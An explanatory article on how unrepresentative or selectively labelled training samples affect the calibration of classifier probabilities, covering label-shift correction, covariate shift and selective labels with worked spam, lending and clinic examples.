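# Representative training data and the quality of a classifier's probabilities

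## What is a classifier's output distribution, and what makes it good?

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of labels. A spam filter sorts an email into spam or legitimate; other classifiers route support requests, flag abusive posts or read medical scans. Many classifiers also give every possible label a probability for each input, and those probabilities together are the classifier's output distribution. For example, an email might get 0.70 for spam and 0.30 for legitimate.

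A classifier's probabilities matter because people act on them. If losing a legitimate email does nine times as much harm as letting a spam email through, the sensible rule is to block an email only when its probability of spam is above 0.9, since at 0.9 the two expected harms are equal. But this rule works only if 90% of the emails given a probability of 0.9 are spam.

A small spam filter computes the probability that an email is spam from a weighted sum. It first turns the email into features, such as whether it contains a link or comes from an unknown sender. Each feature has a weight, and the filter adds the weights of the features it finds to a constant. Suppose the constant is −1.5, the phrase "act now" adds 1.25, an unknown sender adds 0.6 and a link adds 0.5. An email with all three features has a sum of 0.85. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), converts a sum s into a number between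 0 and 1, in this case 0.70. With more than two labels, each label j gets its own sum s_j, and the usual formula (the softmax) divides e^(s_j) by the total of these terms over all the labels, so that the results add up to 1. Most large neural networks that classify also end in this step, though they have millions or billions of weights.

A training program sets the weights by running through emails that people have already labelled and adjusting the weights to reduce a penalty for wrong probabilities. The usual penalties are strictly proper scoring rules, which Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, defines as scores whose expected value is lowest when the stated distribution is the true one. If 70% of the emails with certain features are spam, a filter gets the lowest average penalty by giving them a spam probability of exactly 0.70. So a flexible filter with plenty of data tends to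 learn the frequencies in its training sample.

### Ten emails

Take a filter that has scored ten new emails, which someone then checked by hand. The figures are invented.

| Email | Probability of spam | What it was | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | spam | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 0.65 | spam | 0.1225 |
| 3 | 0.35 | spam | 0.4225 |
| 4 | 0.30 | spam | 0.4900 |
| 5 | 0.30 | spam | 0.4900 |
| 6 | 0.25 | legitimate | 0.0625 |
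| 7 | 0.15 | legitimate | 0.0225 |
| 8 | 0.10 | legitimate | 0.0100 |
| 9 | 0.10 | legitimate | 0.0100 |
| 10 | 0.05 | legitimate | 0.0025 |

Accuracy is the share of labels that are correct. If the filter labels an email spam when the probability of spam is above 0.5, it catches emails 1 and 2, misses 3, 4 and 5, and labels the other five correctly. Its accuracy is 70%.

Yet the filter ranks the emails perfectly, giving every spam email a higher probability than every legitimate one. This ability to rank is called discrimination. Its usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen spam email scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one. The spam email scores higher in all 25 such pairs in the table, so the AUROC is 1.0, the maximum; guessing would give 0.5. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.28 would raise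 accuracy to 100%, though nobody could know to do that without checking some emails first. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would still be 1.0 if every probability in the table were halved.

A classifier is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, writes this condition as P(Y = 1 | p̂ = p) = p, which means that among all cases given probability p, a fraction p are positive. For example, about 70% of the emails given 0.70 should be spam. The invented filter is badly calibrated. It gave emails 3 to 6 an average probability of 0.30, but three of the four were spam. It is also too cautious about emails 1 and 2. Under the nine-to-one rule, this filter would never block an email.

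The condition refers to "all the cases", so it always concerns a particular population of emails. Molas points out that calibration depends on the data as much as on the model. The same filter can be calibrated on one company's mail and miscalibrated on another's.

Two numbers are in common use for scoring the probabilities themselves. The expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts predictions into bins and averages the gaps:

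$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b\right|$$

Here n is the number of predictions, n_b the number in bin b, p̄_b the average stated probability in the bin and ȳ_b the share of emails in it that were spam. With five bins of equal width, the emails in the table fall into three. The four emails below 0.2 have an average probability of 0.10 and none was spam, so the gap is 0.10. The four between 0.2 and 0.4 average 0.30 and a share of 0.75 were spam, so the gap is 0.45. The two between 0.6 and 0.8 average 0.70 and both were spam, so the gap is 0.30. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.28, whereas a perfectly calibrated model would score 0.

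That figure depends on the number of bins. The same ten emails give 0.33 with fifteen bins, the number Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) used to test a commercial classifier in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*. Ten emails are far too few for a serious estimate with either number of bins. Conventions also differ when there are more than two labels. The common practice, which Deußer and colleagues follow for multiple-choice questions, is to compare only the highest probability with how often its label is right. Resin points out that full calibration also requires the rest of the output distribution to match the frequencies.

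The Brier score has no bins. It is the average squared distance between the probability and the outcome y, which is 1 for spam and 0 otherwise:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

The last column of the table adds up to 1.695, so the Brier score is 0.17 after rounding. Lower scores are better. Resin uses a version that sums over all the labels, which in a yes/no task gives exactly double, 0.34 here. Published Brier scores are therefore comparable only if they were computed with the same formula.

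Why bother with both? Consider a second filter that gives every email 0.5. Half of the ten emails were spam, so its ECE is 0, which is perfect, and it is useless: its AUROC is 0.5 and it cannot tell any email from any other. Its Brier score is 0.25, worse than the first filter's 0.17. The Brier score registers both kinds of failure, and statisticians have long known how to take it apart:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

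Uncertainty is the score from giving every email the base rate, the share of spam in the population. Here that score is 0.25. To estimate miscalibration, Resin uses isotonic regression, which finds the remapping of the probabilities that best fits the outcomes without reversing their order, and measures how much the score improves. For the first filter, the remapping sends emails 1 to 5 to 1 and the rest to 0, and the score drops to zero. Its error splits into 0.17 − 0.25 + 0.25, and all of it is miscalibration. For the filter that always gives 0.5, the split is 0 − 0 + 0.25. The first filter is worth repairing, and a small labelled sample might be enough to do it, but remapping the second filter's probabilities won't improve it.

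This problem also occurs in practice. Recalibration adjusts a finished model's probabilities using a labelled sample. Resin re-examined a recalibration method that its proposers had recommended based on calibration error alone. On a benchmark of images in 100 categories, averaged over seven models, the method removed more than 90% of the miscalibration but reduced accuracy from 77.5% to 48.3%.

### What the training sample can be

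The frequencies a filter learns are only as reliable as its training sample, and arguments about samples often confuse three properties. Suppose 10% of a company's incoming mail is spam and one email in 5,000 is a fake invoice. The filter's deployment population is all the mail it will handle there.

A representative sample contains kinds of cases and labels in the same proportions as the deployment population. Ten thousand emails drawn at random from last month's mail would be representative if next month's mail looks the same. About 1,000 of them would be spam and about two would be fake invoices, though there is roughly a one in seven chance of getting no fake invoices.

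Coverage is a looser requirement than representativeness. A sample has coverage if it contains enough of every kind of case in the deployment population to learn from, in whatever proportion. The random draw probably fails on fake invoices, since no filter learns much from two examples. A representative sample can cover rare kinds too, but it may have to be very large. Collecting 500 emails of each of ten kinds gives coverage with fewer emails. That sample is far from representative, because fake invoices make up a tenth of it but only one in 5,000 emails in the deployment population. A filter trained on it could learn to recognise fake invoices very well and still, in daily use, greatly overestimate the probability that an email is a fake invoice.

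Curated data are data that someone has selected, filtered, balanced or written on purpose. Curation describes how a sample was made, while coverage and representativeness describe what it contains. The 5,000 balanced emails are curated, and they have coverage but aren't representative. If the company's staff weighted them to match its real traffic, they would be representative too. If the staff instead removed every message that was garbled or hard to label, they would make the sample less representative and reduce its coverage, because garbled messages will keep arriving. Data taken as found can also be unrepresentative. For example, a folder of emails that employees reported as spam lacks the spam that fooled them.

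So evidence that the developers chose their data carefully is weak evidence that the probabilities fit my mail, and vice versa.

### Classifying without examples

Until recently, most classifiers handled one task. A company that wanted a spam filter collected labelled emails and either trained a model on them or fine-tuned a general language model such as Google's BERT, which means training it further on those emails. To add a third label, such as "newsletter", the company had to collect examples and train again. But it knew what was in the training sample and could compare it with its mail.

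In zero-shot classification, the user gives no examples but describes the labels in words at the time of use, and a general model assigns the probabilities. Deußer and colleagues describe how to do this with a language model that writes text. They put the email, the question and the possible answers into a prompt, and give each answer a code that is a single token (the unit of text that such a model processes), for example Yes and No. The model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. They keep only the probabilities of the codes and rescale them to add up to 1. If Yes has 0.63 and No has 0.27, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens, the result is 0.70 for spam and 0.30 for legitimate. In practice, this discards little of the probability. For Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, the valid codes had a median of 0.997 of the total.

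The "zero" in "zero-shot" refers to the number of task examples the model is given. The model has still been trained on a large amount of data, which its developer chose and the user usually cannot inspect. Its probabilities therefore depend on a training sample, but nobody chose that sample to represent this company's mail.

The clearest current case is Jev, a commercial general-purpose classifier from TypeSafe AI. The company's founder, Diogo Almeida (2026), announced it in September 2026 in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* as a model that writes no text and only returns decisions from options the user has defined. The user sends a text or a data record with one or more questions, each of a set type. According to TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* to the product, a Choice question picks an option from a list, a Score question places the input on a rubric, and a Noul question returns a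 number from 0 to 1 for whether a statement is true. (Noul is short for Bernoulli, the probability distribution for yes/no outcomes, as Willison (2026) reports from the company's chief executive in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*.) In an example from *What is Jev?* (2026), an independent explainer by Jevals, a message demanding a small fee to release a parcel from customs gets 0.96 as a phishing attempt. Choice and Score answers also carry a separate "confidence" value, which is easy to mistake for a probability. With three options and a top probability of 0.70, for example, the confidence is 0.55. Almeida promises that "All answers are accompanied with calibrated probabilities and confidence scores", and credits a training method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. The company has not published the model's size, architecture or training data.

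Jev does well at a wide range of tasks. Deußer and colleagues ran it on 37 public datasets, with no task-specific training, and it scored higher than Qwen3.8-27B on 27 of them. Its probabilities are harder to summarize. On 5,574 text messages, Jev and Qwen were almost equally good at finding spam, with F1 scores of 0.938 and 0.940, but Jev's ECE was 0.033 and Qwen's was 0.006. (F1 combines the share of spam that a filter catches with the share of flagged messages that are spam.) The results of a test on prompt injections, which are inputs written to hijack a language model with planted instructions, resembled those for the ten emails above. Jev ranked the examples almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.982, but missed half of the attacks at the ordinary threshold of 0.5. The test had only 116 examples, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but this is the pattern to expect from a model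 that ranks well and gives positives too low a probability.

Does an unrepresentative training sample bias a classifier's probabilities? And when a model performs well across many domains with no further training, does that show that its developers curated the data? A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the other, because a model can owe its ranking to wide coverage in its training data and still give probabilities that don't fit any particular user's mail. Nobody outside TypeSafe AI can answer the second question for Jev by looking at its training data.

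## Why does an unrepresentative training sample bias a classifier's probabilities?

A flexible filter with plenty of data learns the label frequencies in its training sample because matching them minimizes its average penalty. Suppose a share q of the training emails with a given set of features is spam, and the filter gives each of those emails probability p of being spam. Its average Brier penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². The slope of this expression is 2(p − q), so the penalty is lowest at p = q. The other common penalty, the log loss, is −ln p for a spam email and −ln(1 − p) for a legitimate one, and its average is also lowest at p = q. Vucetic and Obradovic rely on this in *Classification on Data with Biased Class Distribution* when they treat the outputs of a neural network trained on squared error as approximate class probabilities.

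This calculation doesn't use the deployment population. If 90% of the emails with certain features are spam in the sample but only 32% are in a company's incoming mail, the filter with the lowest possible training penalty outputs 0.90 for those emails. A larger network or ten times as many emails from the same source would only bring the output closer to 0.90, so this error, unlike most in machine learning, doesn't shrink as the data grow.

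### How selection changes the frequencies

How far the two frequencies differ depends on how emails got into the sample. Zadrozny's *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (2004) gives the standard formal description. Each example is a triple (x, y, s), where x is the features, y is the label, and s is 1 if the example entered the sample and 0 if it didn't. The learner sees only the examples with s = 1. If these are not a random sample of all the examples, Zadrozny calls the sample biased. The classifier then learns P(y | x, s = 1), but its user wants P(y | x).

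Bayes' rule connects the two, and the connection is simplest in odds. The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p), so 0.90 corresponds to odds of 9. For emails with features x:

$$\text{odds of spam in the sample} = \text{odds of spam in deployment} \times \frac{P(s=1 \mid x, \text{spam})}{P(s=1 \mid x, \text{legitimate})}$$

The last factor, which we can call the selection ratio, is how many times more likely a spam email with these features was to enter the sample than a legitimate email with the same features. If a classifier learns the sample's frequencies perfectly, this ratio accounts for all the bias in its probabilities. Zadrozny distinguishes four cases by what selection depends on, and the ratio takes a different form in each.

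| Selection depends on | Selection ratio | Effect on the learned odds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither features nor label | 1 | None: the sample is random |
| Features only | 1 for every input | None, given enough examples of each input |
| Label only | One number, the same for every input | All wrong by the same factor |
| Features and label together | Varies between inputs, usually unknown | Wrong by unknown amounts |

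Selection on features alone (covariate shift) therefore does not change how often each label occurs for a given input, although it can still harm classifiers trained on limited data. The two cases where selection depends on the label do bias the probabilities, and they differ greatly in how much of the bias a user can correct.

### When only the base rate differs

Training samples often contain the wrong share of each label, sometimes by design. Vucetic and Obradovic mention developers of medical tests, who collect a disproportionate number of patients with a rare condition so that the classifier misses few of them. Labels can also cost more for one class than for another. Vucetic and Obradovic were interested in disordered proteins, which do not fold into a single fixed structure. Crystallographers hesitate to report that a protein is disordered, since a failed crystallization might just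 be a procedural error, so the databases contain far too many ordered proteins. Nobody had a good estimate of how common disordered proteins are in nature.

Suppose a developer trains the spam filter on 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate emails, and picks the emails at random within each label. The selection ratio is then the same for every email. It equals the base-rate odds in the training sample divided by the base-rate odds in deployment. Dividing it out gives the correction for label shift:

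$$\text{deployment odds} = \text{training odds} \times \frac{\text{deployment base-rate odds}}{\text{training base-rate odds}}$$

Suppose a combination of features occurs in 9% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail. In a training sample of 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate emails, 90 spam emails and 10 legitimate ones have it, so the filter learns to give such an email a 0.90 probability of being spam. At the company that uses the filter, only 5% of mail is spam. Of 10,000 incoming emails, 45 of the 500 spam emails and 95 of the 9,500 legitimate ones have the combination, so the right probability is 45 out of 140, or about 0.32. The formula gives the same answer. Multiplying the training odds of 9 by the deployment base-rate odds of 1/19, then dividing by the training base-rate odds of 1, gives odds of about 0.47, which is a probability of 0.32.

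Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved this result in a slightly different form. With p for the classifier's probability, b for the base rate in training and b′ for the base rate in deployment, the corrected probability is

$$p' = \frac{b'(p - pb)}{b - pb + b'p - bb'}$$

The proof needs one assumption, that emails within each label look the same in both populations. It uses the ratio of how probable the email's exact features are among spam to how probable they are among legitimate mail. Elkan observed that the classifier's output and the training base rate determine this ratio, so the two probabilities themselves aren't needed. Because the theorem is about true probabilities, it holds for any learning method, provided that p was correct for the training population.

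The size of the correction varies a lot along the scale. For a filter trained on half spam:

| Filter's output | Right figure if 1% of mail is spam | If 5% is | If 80% is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.97 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.997 |

These errors change decisions. Under the nine-to-one rule, a company should block an email only if the probability that it is spam is above 0.9. If the company applies that threshold to the uncorrected outputs where 5% of mail is spam, about two in three of the emails right at the threshold are legitimate. The correct threshold for the uncorrected outputs is 0.994.

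The correction doesn't change the ranking of the emails. It multiplies every email's odds by the same positive number, so an email that scored above another still does, and AUROC stays the same. In the weighted-sum filter, the correction adds −2.94 (the natural logarithm of 1/19) to the constant and leaves the weights unchanged. A classifier can therefore have excellent discrimination and badly wrong probabilities at once. A base-rate error could explain Jev's results on prompt injections, but so could other faults. A Jev user can't apply the formula because it requires the training base rate, which TypeSafe AI has not published.

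With three or more labels, correcting for the label shares can change how emails rank by their probability of one label. The general rule, given by Vucetic and Obradovic, is to multiply each label's probability by its deployment share over its training share, then rescale so that the results add up to 1. For example, a filter trained on equal numbers of spam, newsletters and personal mail might give one email probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 for those labels and another 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02. If the deployment shares are 5%, 15% and 80%, the corrected spam probabilities are 0.19 and 0.22, so the second email now ranks higher. The correction still preserves the order of the emails by their odds between any two labels.

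Users also need to know their own base rate, and they can't get it by averaging the filter's outputs. In the example above, the filter gives 0.90 to the 140 emails with the telltale combination and 0.48 to the other 9,860, so its average output is 0.485 in a population where 5% is spam. Tasche (2013), in *The Law of Total Odds*, argues that such averaging is conceptually unsound when the training shares are unrepresentative, and proposes an unbiased estimator based on odds. Vucetic and Obradovic use the classifier's known error rates. Only emails with the combination score above 0.5, so the filter flags 9% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail. It flagged 1.4% of the company's mail, which implies a spam share of 5%, since 0.09 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.014. Neither method requires labeling the new mail, but Vucetic and Obradovic's can be far off when samples are small. In one of their examples,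 a classifier that is right 80% of the time on each label assigns 90% of the cases to one label, and the equation gives that label an impossible share of 117%.

Some developers deliberately distort the base rate to build the costs of errors into the classifier. Suppose the software always blocks email that scores above 0.5, but the company wants to block only email with a spam probability above 0.9. Elkan's paper gives the required change, which is to count every legitimate training email nine times. A score of 0.5 then corresponds to a spam probability of 0.9. Elkan advised against this for the standard methods of the time, arguing that rebalancing has little effect on what Bayesian and decision-tree methods learn, and recommended training on the sample as given and choosing the threshold afterwards. That seems right for anyone who wants usable probabilities, since a rebalanced filter's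 outputs mislead anyone who doesn't know the factor used.

All this assumes that spam and legitimate email each look the same in the training sample as in the company's email, and that assumption can easily fail. If the developer took spam from an old public archive, the company's spam will contain tricks that the archive lacks. Discarding legitimate emails to balance the sample preserves the assumption only if the developer discards them at random. If the developer discards garbled ones first, selection depends on an email's features as well as its label.

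### Scores or probabilities?

A spam filter trained on balanced data may give an average output of 0.485 on mail that is 5% spam. The person who trained it may conclude that its outputs are only scores for ranking emails, and that calling them probabilities is misleading.

The label-shift formula is a good reason to think that the classifier's outputs are more than a ranking. It can convert 0.90 into 0.32 because 0.90 is the correct probability for a different population, the balanced sample, in which 90% of such emails are spam, so only the base rate is wrong. If the outputs only ranked emails, no formula could make that conversion, because any number that kept the email in the same place in the ranking would do equally well.

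The choice of words matters in practice because people who think of the outputs as scores tend to correct them by rescaling, for example by multiplying every output by the same number so that the average is 0.05. This corrects the average but not the individual probabilities. For this filter the number is about 0.103, so the email that should get 0.32 would get 0.09. No email could get more than 0.103, so the company would never block anything.

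The objection does hold for classifiers whose probabilities aren't correct for any population. Elkan points out that naive Bayes classifiers, which treat features as independent within each label, usually rank cases well but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. The independence assumption causes this error even when the training sample is representative. Elkan's theorem assumes the probabilities were correct in training, so it can't fix them. Recalibrating on labelled cases from the deployment population sometimes can.

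### When the outcome affects who gets into the sample

A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) describes the same difficulty in bail, where courts observe misconduct only among defendants they release, and in health care, where some outcomes are known only for patients who receive treatment or stay in follow-up. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A literature review in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) also found it in child welfare, hiring, financial auditing and content moderation.

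If the lender decided from the recorded features alone, this would be selection on features, and the repayment rate among accepted applicants with a given record would match the rate among all applicants with that record. But lenders often use information that isn't in the recorded features. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, give the example of staff who turn down an applicant because of a court judgment that the scoring model doesn't include. An old model may also have selected applicants using a feature that has since been removed from the data because of privacy rules. In either case, accepted and rejected applicants with identical records differ in how likely they are to repay.

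Of 100 applicants with identical records, 20 would default. A perceptive loan officer accepts 45 of the 80 who would repay and 5 of the 20 who would default. The training sample then has 50 loans with 5 defaults, so a classifier learns a default probability of 0.10, half the true figure. The selection ratio, which is the acceptance rate of defaulters divided by that of repayers, is 0.25/0.5625, or 0.44. Another group of applicants may have met a less perceptive officer and have a ratio near 1, so no single correction factor would work for both groups.

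The lender cannot detect the error from its records, which contain 50 accepted applicants, 5 of whom defaulted, and 50 rejected applicants with no outcome. If 15 of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, the true default rate among all applicants is 20%, and if 5 would have, it is 10%, but the records are the same in both cases. Testing on loans held back from training doesn't help, because those are also accepted loans. About 10% of them default, so the classifier looks calibrated.

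More data of the same kind cannot remove the uncertainty caused by hidden outcomes. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) describes a population in which only a quarter of the outcomes are visible, half of them 0 and half of them 1. A predictor that always answers 0 and one that always answers 1 do equally well on the visible cases. If all the hidden outcomes are 0, the first has an average loss of 0.25 in the worst half of cases and the second has a loss of 1. If the hidden outcomes are all 1, the figures swap. In the paper's simulation, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 cases reduced the average width of the interval for a predictor's tail loss (its average loss in the worst quarter of cases) from 0.614 to 0.147, but the part of that width due to hidden outcomes stayed at 0.095.

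Without any assumptions, the records only narrow the default rate in the invented group to between 5%, if every rejected applicant would have repaid, and 55%, if none would have. Mansouri narrows such ranges further by assuming that the odds of the outcome differ between hidden and observed cases with the same features by at most some factor. A factor of 2 gives a range of 7.6% to 14.1%, which excludes the true rate of 20%, and a factor of 4 gives 6.4% to 20.4%. The factor has to come from knowledge of how the lender works, and choosing one that is too small gives false confidence. Mansouri tested this on real loans with known outcomes from LendingClub, an American lending platform, hiding about 55% of the outcomes in a way that depended on repayment. Model comparisons that assumed no hidden dependence picked a winner in all 120 cases and were wrong in 16. At one of the two tail levels tested,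 allowing for the true factor of 3 gave the right winner in 37 of 60 comparisons and left the other 23 undecided.

Economists met the problem long before machine learning did. The classic treatment, published in *Econometrica* in 1979, began as a working paper by Heckman (1977), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*. Wages are observable only for people who work, and many women in the data did not. A regression of wages on personal characteristics, fitted to the women who worked, mixes up what determines wages with what determines whether a woman takes a job. Having children, for example, could seem to lower wages when it only affects the decision to work. In Heckman's notation the average observed wage is

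$$E(Y_1 \mid X_1, \text{selected}) = X_1\beta_1 + E(U_1 \mid U_2 > -X_2\beta_2)$$

where X₁β₁ is the relationship the economist wants, X₂ contains the characteristics that affect working, and U₁ and U₂ are the unrecorded influences on wages and on working. If the unrecorded influences are unrelated, the last term is zero and the selected sample does no harm. Otherwise the regression has left out a variable. Heckman showed how to estimate the missing term from a model of who works and add it to the regression, on the assumption that U₁ and U₂ follow a joint normal distribution.

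So the error can be corrected, but only with assumptions about the cases nobody observed. When selection depends on both the features and the label, Zadrozny writes, we "cannot hope to learn a mapping from features to labels" unless we have further variables that account for the selection. One candidate is a shadow variable, which predicts the outcome but had no influence of its own on the selection. A lender is unlikely to have one. Bücker (2026) proves a version of this in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, showing that if a lender scores applicants to predict repayment as well as possible, any characteristic that improves the prediction influences the lending decision.

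Bücker's data come from a German bank that received 9,780 credit applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. An earlier analysis, co-authored by Bücker, used the time an applicant had lived at the current address as the shadow variable. That variable hardly predicted repayment, with a test statistic of 0.33 where the usual standard is 10. The earlier estimate implies that, among applicants with the same recorded characteristics, the odds of acceptance were 939 times higher for those who would repay than for those who would default. The approximate 95% range runs from 1.6 to about 630,000, and the 99% range has no lower limit. Given the same record, the bank's decisions may therefore have been barely related to repayment or almost entirely determined by it.

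Some groups never enter the sample. Of the 390,644 applications to LendingClub in 2012 that Mansouri analysed, 180,903 had a recorded credit score below the lender's minimum of 660, and none of these became loans. A model can still output a default probability for such an applicant, but *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that it does so by extrapolating, which may or may not be correct. No sensible odds factor can make up for this lack of coverage.

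Kozodoi and colleagues had unusually good evidence of how large the error is in practice, because Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of those loans, 66% went bad, against 39% of the loans it had accepted in the normal way. Estimates of a model's AUROC from accepted loans alone differed from its value on the random sample by about 0.12. However, these gaps don't cleanly measure selection on the outcome. Monedo's approvals were fully automated, and the researchers think its selection depended mostly on recorded features, which would also make accepted applicants safer than the rest. They note that the two kinds of selection are hard to tell apart in practice, because data on the unrecorded factors are unavailable.

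Outside information can reduce the uncertainty. If applications are assigned to loan officers roughly at random and some officers are more lenient than others, the lenient officers' extra loans show what happened to people whom a strict officer would have refused. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses this to determine a classifier's error, or at least bound it. A lender can also look for missing outcomes, if they exist somewhere. In Mansouri's experiments with hidden repayments, recovering a well-chosen 16% of them removed a median of 61% of the remaining ambiguity, compared with 16% when they were chosen at random. Monedo used the most direct method, accepting some applicants at random and waiting for the outcomes, but it was expensive because two thirds of those loans went bad.

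## When does an unrepresentative training sample do no harm?

In an invented example, a clinic wants a classifier that gives the probability that a patient will miss an appointment. Patients who live nearby miss 20% of their appointments, and patients who live far away miss 60%. Nearby patients make up 90% of the clinic's patients but half of the training sample.

If the classifier can't tell nearby patients from distant ones, it learns the sample's average, 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.40, and gives that probability to everyone. The clinic's real rate is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the classifier predicts 40 missed appointments in every 100 when the clinic will have 24. A classifier that can use the patient's address learns 0.20 for nearby patients and 0.60 for distant ones. Both probabilities are also right at the clinic, because neither depends on the sizes of the groups.

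An unrepresentative sample need not do harm if only the mix of inputs differs, which is called covariate shift. The classifier learns the frequencies in its sample, and these are still correct for each kind of patient. The sample needs to include every kind of patient, though not in the right proportions, and the classifier needs to be flexible enough to express how the probability varies between them.

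Trained on a representative sample, the cruder classifier would have given every patient a probability of 0.24. That is calibrated, but it doesn't help the clinic decide whom to phone with a reminder, and it stops being calibrated when the clinic's mix of patients changes. The classifier that uses addresses stays calibrated at any mix.

Applying the label-shift formula here would turn the correct probabilities of 0.20 and 0.60 into 0.11 and 0.42. Someone who has just learned the formula might apply it because the base rate is 0.40 in the sample and 0.24 at the clinic, but a difference in base rates doesn't show which kind of shift produced it. To find out, a user has to know how the developer collected the sample or check some labelled cases from the deployment population.

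### Which learning methods does selection on inputs affect?

Zadrozny classified learning methods by what their output depends on as the training sample grows without limit. The output of a "local" learner depends only on the probability of the label given the input, so selecting the sample by input does no harm in the limit. The output of a "global" learner also depends on how common each input is.

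Logistic regression, the method behind the weighted-sum spam filter, is local in this scheme. Naive Bayes is global because it treats the features as independent, and selection on one feature changes how they occur together. Decision trees are global because they choose each split by comparing label frequencies averaged over many kinds of cases. Support vector machines, which find the boundary with the widest gap between two classes, can be either. They are local if a boundary can separate the classes perfectly, because then only the examples nearest the boundary determine its position. They are global if the classes overlap, because the usual version adds up penalties for examples on the wrong side, so regions with more examples have more influence on the boundary.

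Zadrozny tested this on Adult, a standard dataset of census records, by making people under 30 nine times as likely to enter the training sample as older people and testing on the full mix of ages. As the skewed sample grew, the extra error it caused shrank for logistic regression, while naive Bayes got worse. The support vector machine improved with more data but always kept some extra error. The decision trees did surprisingly well, possibly because the selection distorts which splits the tree chooses but leaves the label frequencies at the ends of its branches correct.

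The division assumes that the model can fit the true relation. Logistic regression is local only if that relation has the logistic form. Zadrozny's illustration used data generated from a logistic curve, so the fitted curve was unlikely to be wrong. A model that is too simple for the data has to make errors somewhere, and the training mix determines where. For example, the best straight line through the curve y = x² has a slope of 1 if the data lie evenly between 0 and 1, and a slope of 5 if they lie evenly between 2 and 3. So whether a skewed mix does harm depends on how well the model suits the problem, not just on which method is used.

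Zadrozny therefore advises including every variable that affected selection as an input, even one with no direct bearing on the outcome. For a model of a drug's side effects, this means recording whatever doctors consider when they decide who gets the drug. If address affected that decision but the clinic didn't record it, the clinic has the same problem as the lender whose staff used unrecorded information, and a more flexible model won't help.

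Selection on inputs also distorts test results, even for a classifier whose probabilities are all correct. The classifier that gives 0.20 and 0.60 has a Brier score of 0.20 on the balanced sample and 0.17 at the clinic, because the clinic has a larger share of nearby patients, who are easier to predict. Zadrozny therefore considered correcting for selection more important in evaluation than in training.

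### How far can the sample differ?

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, worked out the price of a skewed mix. They studied ordinary training, which minimizes the log loss on the sample with no correction. If the model can express the true relation, the extra loss in deployment that comes from having limited data is at most proportional, apart from a logarithmic factor, to

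$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(I_T\, I_S^{-1})}{n}$$

where n is the number of training examples. I_S and I_T are Fisher information matrices, which measure how much an average example from the training population and the deployment population reveals about the model's parameters. They also proved that no algorithm can improve on ordinary training by more than a constant factor.

For the clinic, the numerator reduces to a simple sum: each group's share at the clinic divided by its share in the sample.

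| Nearby : distant patients in the sample | Extra loss at the clinic (representative sample = 1) |
|---|---|
| 90 : 10 | 1 |
| 75 : 25 | 0.8 |
| 50 : 50 | 1 |
| 10 : 90 | 4.6 |
| 1 : 99 | 45 |
| 0 : 100 | No limit |

The balanced sample is exactly as good as the representative one, and a 75:25 sample is better than both. The developer needs much more data only when a common group is rare in the sample. If nearby patients make up 1% of the sample, the developer needs 45 times as much data.

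Ge and colleagues argue that modern models have so many parameters that they can nearly express the true relation, as the theorem requires. That's plausible, but the theorem doesn't apply directly to large neural networks, because its main version assumes a training loss with a single minimum and a sample larger than a threshold that grows with the number of parameters. Ge and colleagues also show that ordinary training is no longer the best choice when the model cannot express the true relation.

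### Choosing the sample by label on purpose

Selection by label biases probabilities, but it multiplies every case's odds by the same factor. The weighted sum in logistic regression is the logarithm of the odds, so the selection changes only the constant, as in the correction for the spam filter.

Epidemiologists rely on unrepresentative samples in case-control studies, which recruit people who have a disease and compare them with a sample of people who don't. Prentice and Pyke (1979), in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies*, showed that researchers can fit the ordinary logistic model to such data as if they had followed a group forward in time, and the odds ratios and their standard errors will be correct in large samples.

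Political scientists have the same problem with wars. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, assembled 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries since the Second World War, of which only 1,042 were at war. They recommend collecting all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, then correcting the constant:

$$\beta_0 = \hat\beta_0 - \ln\left[\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\bar y}{1-\bar y}\right]$$

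Here β̂₀ is the constant fitted to the sample, β₀ is the corrected constant, τ is the share of wars in the population and ȳ is their share in the sample. When the sample has equal numbers of wars and non-wars, the correction subtracts 5.67 from the constant, so a pair that gets a war probability of 0.90 in the sample has a corrected probability of 0.03. A researcher who wants to add a new variable can code about 2,000 pairs instead of 300,000.

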